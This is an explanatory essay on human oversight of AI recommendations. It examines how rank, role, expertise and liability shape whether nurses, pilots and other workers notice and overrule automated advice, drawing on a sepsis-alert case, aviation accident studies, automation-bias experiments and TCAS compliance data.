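# Professional hierarchy and who feels entitled to overrule an AI recommendation

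## What has to happen before a wrong recommendation is overruled

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Regulators, employers and AI developers rely on such oversight as a safeguard, often under the name "human in the loop".

The overseer, the person expected to catch an AI system's errors, usually has to judge a recommendation, which is an alert, a score or a proposed decision indicating what to do or what is probably true. Overseers are often nurses, airline first officers, caseworkers or clerks. They work under superiors and within rules about who decides what, and they can face consequences for a wrong call. Whether anyone corrects a bad recommendation therefore depends partly on who feels entitled to object and whether others listen.

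### A sepsis alert in Nevada

A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The charge nurse, who runs the unit during a shift, told Hart to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working well enough. He warned that so much fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

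That version is Hart's account, as reported in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A hospital spokesperson said they could not comment on a specific case, and that the hospital sees AI as one tool among many, which "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". An earlier Associated Press version, in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), says the patient ended up with a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine or an outright refusal. Both versions include the alert, the nurse's objection, a superior who sided with the protocol and a physician whose decision settled the matter.

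The protocol also may not have been wrong for this patient. Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025), in *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, found no prospective studies of emergency fluids in people on long-term dialysis. Several retrospective studies of such patients with sepsis found no link between the amount of fluid and the rate of intubation or death. Another review, *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, reports much the same for patients with kidney or heart failure, and adds that clinicians often try to avoid giving them the full standard dose. Many clinicians therefore share Hart's worry, but nobody can show that he prevented a disaster. Neither account of the case establishes whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right, and Hart disputed the treatment that the protocol attached to it. Overseers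 will often have a good reason to doubt a recommendation but no proof that it is wrong.

### Four steps, and how each could have failed

Overruling a wrong recommendation requires four things. Someone has to notice the error, feel entitled to act on it, and have permission to do so. Then the people whose cooperation is needed for the change have to heed the objection.

In the Henderson case, Hart had to physically examine the patient to notice that the recommendation was wrong. The alert and the protocol already called for a drip, and a nurse in more of a hurry could have started it before seeing the catheter. Frequent false alarms make such a careful examination less likely. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Policy requires bedside staff to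 evaluate every alert, which pulls them away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

The best-known reason people fail to notice an error is automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation although other information contradicts it. If Hart was right about the danger, giving the fluids with the catheter in plain view would have been one. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when a septic patient waits in the corridor because the system never flagged her. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people with automation bias as less vigilant about both the system and the task, and gives examples among drivers, pilots and missile crews. Researchers have also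 studied the bias in experiments, including with pilots.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with deference to rank because the two can leave identical records. One nurse may give the fluids without noticing the catheter, while another may notice it and worry, but give them because the charge nurse said so. In both cases the chart shows an alert, a protocol and a large dose of saline. Training staff to be more sceptical of software might help the first nurse, but it would do little for the second, because she was deferring to her superior.

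Her problem is felt entitlement, a person's sense that it is their place to object. It can be weaker or stronger than their formal authority, which is what the rules of the job permit them to decide. Hart evidently felt entitled enough to object. He had worked at the hospital for about a decade by then, although he was only on loan to the emergency department. A nurse in her first month might well have assumed that the charge nurse knew something she did not. The alert's route also made objecting harder. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) treats it as a basic design choice whether an AI's output goes to the worker who performs the task or to a supervisor with formal authority. At St. Rose, the recommendation reached Hart as an instruction from the charge nurse, so he could not act on doubts about the software without disobeying a person.

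Outside hospitals, too, how entitled people feel to overrule an AI can differ from their formal authority to do so. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they use at work. A recruiting director could reject the system's suggestion, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Two bank branch managers, by contrast, thought the lending system misjudged customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but the software gave them few ways to record the exception or change the answer.

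Being allowed to refuse one treatment does not give a nurse the power to choose another. Hart had some legal protection for refusing. The Nevada statute reproduced in Public.Law's *NRS 449.205* forbids a hospital to retaliate against a nurse who refuses conduct that would violate the duty to protect patients from harm. That protection is limited, because a reprimand or transfer does not count as retaliation if the employer imposes it "as a form of discipline". But Hart had no legal authority to order dopamine, because prescribing it is outside a staff nurse's scope of practice, the set of acts that a licensed profession may legally perform.

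The federal quality measure for sepsis care makes a similar distinction. Quality Reporting Center (2015) told hospitals that the measure "is not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their best judgment about the fluids. Under the later rules in Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), renal failure is a valid reason to give less than the standard 30 millilitres per kilogram. A physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant has to order the smaller volume and write down why. The rules allowed the exception Hart wanted, but a bedside nurse could not invoke it alone.

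Sometimes staff find they cannot set the system's output aside at all. *Risky Business*, from the American union National Nurses United, reports a winter 2024 survey of 2,300 members in which 29 percent said they could not override the software when they disagreed with its determinations. The union campaigns against hospitals' use of AI and surveyed its own members, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is among nurses generally.

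In Henderson, the objection was nearly not heeded. The charge nurse heard it and repeated the order, but a physician happened to be within earshot and Hart's objection prevailed. The charge nurse's response may have been automation bias or loyalty to the protocol; Hart's account does not settle which. Listeners can have this bias too. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People there found it easier to believe in hundreds of thieves than in a software fault.

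### Override, challenge and escalation

Here, challenging a recommendation means questioning it aloud or in writing. Overriding it means acting against it, or setting it aside, in a way that takes effect. Escalating means passing the disagreement to someone with more authority.

Hart's warning was a challenge. His refusal went further because it delayed the fluids, but it would have lasted only until the charge nurse found someone else to give them. The physician's order turned the refusal into a lasting override. Neither account describes Hart sending for a doctor, so the physician seems to have become involved by chance. A log of overrides would probably list this one under the physician's name and omit the nurse who noticed the catheter.

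Staff can also challenge a system for a long time without overruling it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, asked hospital leaders for a formal discussion before they introduced a wearable monitor on her cancer ward. She told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers and that nurses who raised questions came across as resistant to technology. The hospital piloted the device for about a year and then dropped it, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says the nurses were finding something similar, but it is unclear whether their objections influenced the decision.

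### Status, role, expertise and liability

The physician's word ended the argument, but it is hard to tell whether this was because of the physician's status, role, expertise or liability. Status is the standing that others grant a person because of profession, rank or other characteristics, apart from what that person knows about the case. Role is the person's position in the organisation, including its tasks and formal authority. Expertise is knowledge that bears on the decision, and liability is exposure to legal, professional or workplace penalties if the decision turns out badly. A senior doctor usually has all four, so it is easy to treat them as one thing called seniority.

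Hart and the charge nurse belonged to the same profession, and the obvious difference between them was role, since the charge nurse was directing the shift. Hart knew this patient better because he had examined her. That knowledge let him notice the problem, but he went no further.

Expertise, role and status have different effects, so a remedy for one may not address another. Expertise mainly helps a person notice an error, while role determines what they are allowed to do about it. Status largely affects how others respond to them, although people also internalize their own status and speak up or keep quiet accordingly. A training course may make a clerk better at spotting bad scores without changing her standing with her manager.

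Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gave Scientific American an example of mistaking status for expertise. He first staffed his data science team with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing the nurse if a doctor disagrees, "because they know what's really happening". This is one executive's rule of thumb, and nurses are surely wrong sometimes.

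Liability is the least predictable of the four. Nurses will lean towards giving the fluids if they fear blame for ignoring a sepsis alert, and towards refusing if they fear blame for harming a dialysis patient. According to Euronews, National Nurses United wants protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice, which suggests that the union sees overriding as the riskier choice for its members. Workers can also remain liable for decisions they no longer have the authority to make. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry" and saw it most clearly among the bankers, who had to explain the system's loan refusals to customers.

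### The overseer that policies assume

Policies on AI oversight often assume that the human in the loop is competent and free to say no. At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that keep AI in patient care under physician oversight and do not let it replace physicians' judgment. The AMA's human-in-the-loop policy "ensures that a physician makes a final ...", according to the association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

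American device regulation contains a less explicit version of the same idea in its rules on clinical decision support, which is software that gives health staff alerts, scores or advice about a patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the criteria under which some of this software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One is that the software should let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The criterion doesn't cover what professionals can do if they disagree with a recommendation. Hart examined the patient, which was a kind of independent review, but he still needed a doctor to overhear him before the recommendation was overruled.

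Many doctors probably do feel entitled to overrule an AI recommendation. Lee and colleagues interviewed six health workers, all physicians, and evaluating and overriding the AI was part of their normal practice. "We make the final call," a radiologist told them. With so few interviews, and none with nurses, the study cannot show how far down the hierarchy that confidence extends.

Researchers who study oversight are generally more careful. The framework by Gaube and colleagues says that intervening requires authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and coordination with others. They warn against arrangements that give people the responsibility "but not the agency" to prevent harm. But their worked example, from medical diagnosis, has decisions audited by a senior radiologist, who is about as well placed to object as anyone in a hospital.

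*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes another influential list, from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the system and the situation, and corresponds roughly to noticing. Causal power covers permission and, on a generous reading, being heeded, since an overseer whom everyone ignores changes nothing. Felt entitlement has no obvious place in the list, because a nurse can fully intend to protect the patient and still believe that it isn't her job to contradict the charge nurse.

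Formal authority does not guarantee independent judgment. Drawing on earlier research, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that people over-rely on algorithms even when the final decision is officially theirs. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association calls the human-in-the-loop concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and argues that it is not a sufficient safeguard unless people with the relevant expertise are "empowered at the right points in the system".

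The professions disagree about who should make the final decision. The AMA wants it to be a physician. The American Nurses Association says in a 2026 report, as summarised by HIT Consultant (2026), that nurses remain "the final accountable decision-makers". In Henderson, a charge nurse following a protocol gave the instruction, which stood until a doctor overheard the argument.

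## How rank affects speaking up in airline crews

The physician who ended the argument in Henderson outranked both nurses. Nobody aboard an airliner outranks the captain, so a first officer who thinks the captain is making a mistake has to persuade the captain of it. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, cite accident analyses in which lower-ranking crew members frequently could not get a superior's attention or change the decision.

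United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in December 1978 while its captain was preoccupied with a landing gear fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed him for not responding properly to his crew's remarks about fuel. US Deadly Events' *United Airlines flight 173, crash (ran out of fuel), Portland, OR* reproduces the board's finding that the other two crew members either did not grasp how serious the shortage was or failed to get their concern across. The FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations* reports that the board then recommended that airlines teach captains participative management and give crews assertiveness training.

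A modern cockpit has two pilots, the captain and the first officer. Either may fly while the other monitors. The authority gradient is the perceived difference in power between crew members. When it is steep, even a small correction can feel like insubordination. Earlier studies summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation suggest that whoever is at the controls gains some extra standing, so a first officer monitoring a captain who is flying has to overcome both the captain's rank and that added standing. Becker (2024), in *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, found that most serious events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020 happened while the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. This fits the idea that first officers struggle to correct captains, although captains may also take the controls more often when conditions are bad.

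### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982 a Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in heavy snow, with ice on its wings. The crew had left the engine anti-ice system off. Ice had probably blocked the probes that fed the thrust gauges, which showed full takeoff power while the engines were producing much less.

The NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982) describes a takeoff flown by the first officer. About twelve seconds after the engines began to accelerate, he said, "God, look at that thing, that don't seem right, does it?" Moments later he said again that it was not right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty," apparently reading off the airspeed. The first officer said, "Naw, I don't think that's right," but about nine seconds later he added, "maybe it is," and then, "I don't know." The aircraft climbed briefly,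 struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people, including four in vehicles on the bridge.

Investigators thought the first officer had noticed the slow acceleration, the quiet engines or the position of the thrust levers, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*. The NTSB gave the probable cause as leaving the anti-ice off, deciding to take off with ice on the wings, and the captain's failure to abandon the takeoff when his attention was drawn to the odd readings. The first officer contributed to the earlier mistakes. While they waited to depart, he suggested that the wingtips would shed their ice during takeoff, and he attributed a difference between the engine readings to hot exhaust from the aircraft ahead. On the runway he challenged the captain several times but never told him to stop.

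### Why rank passes for competence

*Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) proposes status generalization as an explanation for the two men's behavior, rather than their personalities or a failure to teach the first officer how to object. People who notice a difference in status treat it as a sign of general competence, even at tasks unrelated to that status. Researchers had already documented this between men and women and between officers and enlisted personnel.

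Both pilots in a cockpit know who holds the higher rank, so before either has done anything, they expect the captain to be better at whatever comes up. If they then disagree about an instrument, both treat that expectation as evidence and suspect that the first officer has misread it. The first officer phrases his doubt tentatively or drops it, and the captain gives it little weight. This can happen without either of them being arrogant or afraid. The first officer who said "Maybe it is" may have been discounting his own judgment in this way, though he may simply have seen the speed rising.

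Milanovich and coauthors gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled pilot and the other copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability. They also rated the pilot higher on teaching ability, which the researchers had included because it was unrelated to rank in the cockpit.

The experiment shows that a label can shift judgments of competence, but it cannot show how strong the effect is between working pilots, because the participants were students rating people on paper. The students' judgments may also have been reasonable. Captains generally have more experience, and a student could sensibly assume that an airline had promoted one of two similar candidates for a reason the biography left out. Deferring to the captain is probably right most of the time, but it becomes dangerous when the first officer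 has seen something the captain has not.

Milanovich and colleagues note that the same first officer who defers to a captain will be assertive with someone lower in rank, whereas a person who is timid by nature should be timid with everybody. If the problem were a lack of skill, teaching first officers to be blunter should largely solve it, but they doubt that it would, because a captain may take bluntness from a junior as an affront. They cite a case in which it increased hostility.

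### Hints and commands

Fischer and Orasanu studied what pilots say to correct each other. They gave 157 male pilots from three major US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents and asked them to write the exact words they would use. In one, the radar shows heavy rain 25 miles ahead and the other pilot is flying straight towards it. Captains read about first officers' mistakes, and first officers read about the same mistakes made by captains. The researchers sorted the requests into six types, from most to least direct.

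| Sample wording | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|
| "Turn 30° right." | Giving a command |
| "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Stating what the crew is obliged to do |
| "Let's go around the weather." | Making a suggestion to the crew |
| "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | Asking a question |
| "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Expressing a preference |
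| "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | Hinting at the problem |

Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Fischer reports in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* that when pilots wrote about something they would do themselves, such as calling air traffic control, captains simply announced it 91 percent of the time. First officers checked that the captain agreed in 57 percent of such statements.

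Captains and first officers were both more direct when the risk was higher. Commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests, and first officers stated a crew obligation 16 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. But first officers still relied mainly on hints when the risk was high, and in those cases they were less direct if the captain's error was embarrassing.

Status is only part of the explanation, because giving orders is part of a captain's role but not a first officer's. Gender seems to have mattered less than rank. In a comparison of 31 women pilots with men, the women captains gave commands and the women first officers hinted, much as the men did. Junior pilots do not always hint, however. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, captains and first officers differed less in how directly they spoke than in the United States, and in one group the first officers switched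 mainly to commands when the risk was high.

Fischer and Orasanu also asked 63 pilots to rate how well each wording would work on them. Both ranks preferred statements of what the crew needed to do over commands, even at high risk, and rated requests higher when they came with a reason. Pilots therefore seem to recognise a good way to correct a colleague but not to use it much. Fischer and Orasanu suspect that ingrained habits are the reason and recommend coaching in specific wordings. They give the training explanation more credit than Milanovich and colleagues do.

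Captains also rated first officers' hints as more effective than their commands. But the researchers had defined an effective request partly as one that keeps the crew on good terms, which favours politeness. The captains also read each hint next to a description of the problem, whereas a captain in flight may not know what the hint is about.

### Who keeps quiet, and why

Those pilots were responding to imagined incidents and had been told to say something. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew about incidents from their own past. On average, respondents had stayed silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up.

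The figures by role come second-hand from *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog compilation that reproduces the study's tables, but their weighted average of 52 percent matches the published abstract. All respondents worked for one European airline. Pursers are the senior flight attendants who lead the cabin crew.

| Role | Respondents | How often they spoke up | Most common reasons for staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
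| Captain | 261 | 87% | Damaging a relationship (53%), negative effect on others (24%) |
| First officer | 334 | 31% | Damaging a relationship (43%), futility (33%), negative label (29%) |
| Purser | 307 | 28% | Conflict between efficiency and safety (70%), punishment (67%), time pressure (41%) |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58% | Punishment (81%), futility (51%), damaging a relationship (42%) |

Pursers outrank flight attendants but spoke up half as often, so silence does not simply increase as rank falls. One plausible reason is that pursers more often have to take their concerns to the cockpit, where raising them may delay the flight. The captains' figure is hard to compare with the rest because Bienefeld and Grote define speaking up as addressing someone of higher status, and no one on board has higher status than the captain. It presumably reflects how readily captains correct their colleagues.

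Only 11 percent of first officers named status differences as a reason for their silence. This fits poorly with a theory based on status but doesn't refute it. A first officer who assumes the captain must be right may never form a concern, and so would have no silence to report. Fear of damaging their relationship with the captain and a sense that speaking up is futile may also be ways that first officers experience a difference in status.

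In interviews, 19 first officers working in Turkey gave many of the same reasons for staying silent, including damaged relationships, negative labels and futility. They also mentioned the captain's manner, gaps in their own knowledge of the rules, and reliance on the captain's experience. That reliance looks like a first-hand account of status generalization, although relying on an experienced colleague can also be sensible.

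In Bienefeld and Grote's later survey of 1,490 aircrew, *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems*, psychological safety helped to explain the link between status and speaking up within a team. Psychological safety is the feeling that one can raise a problem without suffering for it. Whether pursers spoke up to the cockpit depended on how safe they felt among their own cabin crew.

Even people with high status and the right expertise sometimes say nothing. In 1989 an Air Ontario jet crashed after taking off from Dryden, Ontario, with snow on its wings, killing 24 people. Cross (2012), in *Sources of Friction*, recounts that both flight attendants and two of the airline's own captains, who were travelling as passengers, had noticed the snow, but none of them told the captain in command. The surviving flight attendant testified that she expected certain captains not to take such concerns seriously,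 and the inquiry found that the airline had in effect trained its cabin crew not to question pilots. That training cannot explain the silence of the two off-duty captains, who had the expertise and the status but no role on that flight.

### Crews that spoke up and crashed anyway

Cockpit voice recordings provide the best evidence against blaming accidents on crew silence. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) collected transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Their assistants reviewed 14,128 turns of conversation and marked each one in which a crew member raised a possible danger or expressed concern. Crews had spoken up in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was the bombing of Air India Flight 182.

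The assistants also coded safety listening, which is how people respond when someone raises a concern with them. They looked at the next three turns of conversation to see whether anyone acted on the concern, agreed with it, rejected it or ignored it. In 82 accidents the listening was good throughout. Some of those crews had noticed the danger too late, and others could do nothing about it. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns.

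Several of the ignored remarks were hints of the kind Fischer and Orasanu describe. TWA Flight 514 crashed after descending too low. Before the crash, the first officer said, "I hate the altitude jumping around", but the captain was busy looking for the ground and did not acknowledge the remark. On Kalitta Flight 808, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was asking where a strobe light was. The second warning directly told the pilots to keep their speed up, but it had no more effect than the first.

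Noort and colleagues report that junior crew members were listened to less well than captains, but the statistics printed for this result are inconsistent. An F value of 1.345 with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.25, not the printed 0.002. This may be a misprint, but the finding is shaky until someone rechecks the data. Poor listening was also associated with less speaking up, including by junior crew, but it accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation between transcripts.

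National culture appears to affect speaking up more than listening. Noort and colleagues scored each crew by its airline's home country on an index of power distance, the degree to which people accept inequality as legitimate. Junior crew were about 1.5 times less likely to raise a danger when the score was 50 points higher. Captains at higher-scoring airlines raised dangers more often, and the researchers found no sign that they listened less well to their juniors. But an airline's home country is only a rough indicator of how its pilots behave. Fischer and Orasanu had expected from attitude surveys that European crews would be more hierarchical than American ones, and found the opposite.

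The two studies count different things, which could explain why crews seem to speak up more in the recordings than in the survey, where people stayed silent half the time. In the study of recordings, an accident counts as one in which the crew spoke up if anyone in the cockpit, including the captain, made a single remark about any hazard. People usually say something when their aircraft is about to crash. The Air Florida first officer told his captain, "Larry, we're going down, Larry," at the end, and that would presumably have qualified even if he had kept quiet on the runway. Noort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recording can't reveal a worry that nobody voiced.

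The recordings come only from accidents, so they also leave out flights where a first officer objected and the captain corrected the error in time. As a result, nobody can tell from these transcripts how often speaking up prevents a crash, or whether captains listen better on ordinary flights. Airlines closely guard their data on normal flights and close calls.

The survey has other weaknesses, since it depends on memory and on each person's idea of what counted as an occasion to speak. It is still better evidence than the recordings of how often people hold back, though the recordings better show what happens after someone voices a concern. Hesitating to share safety information and being silenced after sharing it both seem to be real problems. Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) report in *The Persistence of Safety Silence* that most of the pilots they asked had experienced at least one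 of these as first officers. Encouraging a junior overseer to object would help only with the hesitation.

Cross describes a 1988 American Airlines flight on which the cabin crew reported smoke and fumes during the approach to Nashville. One flight attendant kept telling the first officer that things were getting worse, but neither pilot took her seriously. The captain began to consider that it might be more than fumes only after an off-duty first officer in the cabin confirmed her report. Improperly packed chemicals were reacting in the hold, and part of the cabin floor had started to sink, but the plane landed safely. The off-duty pilot was a second witness and probably knew more about aircraft, so his status may not have been the only reason the captain took the warning more seriously.

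Pilots have some reason to be wary of calls from the cabin. Cross surveyed 264 pilots, mainly through an online forum, and 85 percent of those who answered the question said flight attendants had at least occasionally given them safety information they considered trivial. But 37 percent of responses indicated that pilots at least occasionally ignored calls from the cabin. Cross also asked what they would do if they had shut down one engine and the cabin crew then reported a fire in the other. Sixteen percent said they would act on the report at once, and the rest said they would first ask for confirmation. He attributes their caution partly to simulator training, which teaches pilots to trust their instruments and checklists and rarely includes a flight attendant calling to suggest they reconsider.

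## How crews respond to automated advice and commands

The pilots in Cross's survey mostly wanted confirmation before acting on a flight attendant's report of fire. Pilots may demand less confirmation when a warning comes from a computer. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in a simulator test shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said such a message was not enough on its own. Airliners carry two pilots partly so each can catch the other's mistakes, and two people watching an automated system ought to help in the same way.

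### Two people and one unreliable aid

The psychologist Linda Skitka tested how people respond to automated advice in a study for NASA with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. *Automation* describes a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and told the students what to do about them. Skitka told the students that the aid was good but imperfect, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave a wrong directive six times, for example by announcing that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not, and failed to announce six other events.

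Skitka randomly picked one student in each pair to be the pilot, who worked the joystick and buttons. The copilot shared responsibility for monitoring and did two-digit multiplication problems to simulate a real copilot's other duties.

On average the students followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If two people each independently missed a wrong directive a little over half the time, both would miss it less than a third of the time, and pairs would have followed about 1.8 wrong directives instead of 3.25. An experiment of this size would probably have detected so large a difference. In a later journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

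Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Students who were told only that they could check the aid against the gauges averaged 3.84 commission errors, and those who were told that they must check it averaged 3.31. A third group was told to check and was also taught about automation bias and how to avoid the errors it causes. That group averaged 2.59. Adding "Verify" to every directive had no effect.

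Skitka reports that training crews about bias worked better than both alternatives. The printed averages and spreads support an advantage over the normal training. But with 32 crews in each group, the gap between training about bias and a plain order to check (2.59 versus 3.31) could well be chance, so explaining the bias may have added less than Skitka suggests. Even the crews trained about bias followed more than two in five of the wrong directives, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

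The students may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the aid anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing, and told them how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people who follow a wrong directive usually haven't checked it. Distrust doesn't seem to be enough to make them check. In another of her experiments, students guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82 percent of the time (the true figure was 94 percent), yet they still followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong ones.

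These experiments mostly concern whether a copilot notices an error, since a copilot who hasn't looked at the gauge has nothing to challenge. They can't show what a copilot would do after spotting one. The students had no real difference in rank that would make the copilot hesitate. They were also taking part for course credit, and pressing the wrong button endangered nobody. People with more at stake might check more carefully, but these students could check a gauge at a glance, while checking a medical score or a benefits decision can take much longer.

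NASA ran a parallel study in which professional pilots flew a more realistic simulator in crews of two, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. The study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether having a second pilot reduced the bias.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested whether holding pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable for their decisions improved their performance, and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This pattern appeared only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Skitka saw something similar among her students: those who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors. The lack of effect from imposed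 accountability does not rule out an effect from real penalties, because an experimenter's demand is much milder than legal liability.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to remember cues that had not been there. An overseer may therefore sincerely report having confirmed a recommendation when they had not.

### A command that outranks the controller

The people in those experiments were free to reject the aid's advice, but pilots have much less freedom with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the last automated defence against a mid-air collision. TCAS uses transponder signals from other aircraft to estimate whether any of them is on course to come dangerously close. The crew usually gets a traffic advisory first, which marks the other aircraft on a display and gives the pilots time to prepare. If the danger grows, they get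 a resolution advisory (RA), a spoken command such as "Climb, climb" with a display of the vertical speeds to fly or avoid. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), from the European air traffic management organisation, sets out the international rule. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They have five seconds to respond to the first advisory and two and a half seconds for any later change. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority. Pilots must comply even if they can see the other aircraft or air traffic control tells them to do something else. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) also requires immediate compliance when an advisory contradicts the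 controller.

The rule was less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL jet to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the advisory to climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was sending them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) afterwards stated explicitly that the advisory takes precedence over the controller's instruction.

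Crews have a practical reason to rank the advisory above the controller. A controller's radar picture can be several seconds old, and the controller does not know an advisory's direction until a pilot reports it. A crew that disobeys its advisory can fly into the path of another aircraft whose crew is obeying. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published in the month of the collision, describes a controller who was busy with another conflict and told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was less than five nautical miles from an oncoming aircraft. Seconds later, the oncoming aircraft's crew received an advisory to descend too, and followed it.

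The rule also changes what pilots and controllers are supposed to say to each other, and it requires controllers to stop giving their usual orders for a few seconds. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires pilots to tell the controller immediately if an advisory makes them depart from an instruction. Controllers should then acknowledge the message and give no further instructions, according to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international controllers' and pilots' federations.

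### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check whether pilots follow resolution advisories (RAs), the instructions that the collision avoidance system TCAS gives them. They found 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess 1,032 of them. Eight seconds after the RA, crews were following it correctly in only 38 percent of these cases, and in 34 percent they counted as flying in the opposite direction.

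The second figure spread quickly. FlightGlobal reported a nearly identical one from the study's first edition, and IFATCA cited the 34 percent in its appeal. Most of the pilots in that third were probably just late, though the figure makes it sound as if they were doing the reverse of what the system commanded.

A pilot can respond correctly to a typical level-off advisory and still appear to have disobeyed it. The aircraft might be climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the command comes. The pilot may take five seconds to react, which leaves three seconds before the measurement at eight seconds. At the standard rate of acceleration, the climb slows by about 480 feet per minute each second, so the aircraft is still climbing at roughly 650 feet per minute when the measurement is taken.

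After the first edition, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for reaction time and for how the aircraft was moving when the advisory began. The table compares it with the original, stricter method. The 12-second columns leave out advisories that had already ended.

| Response | Strict method, 8 seconds | Strict method, 12 seconds | Adjusted method, 8 seconds | Adjusted method, 12 seconds |
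|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No measurable response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Opposite responses fall from about a third under the strict method to 1 percent under the adjusted one. EUROCONTROL also cites 2011 data in which the rate was only 3 percent. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method overcounts opposite responses, but say that deciding which method is better may require data recorded on board the aircraft.

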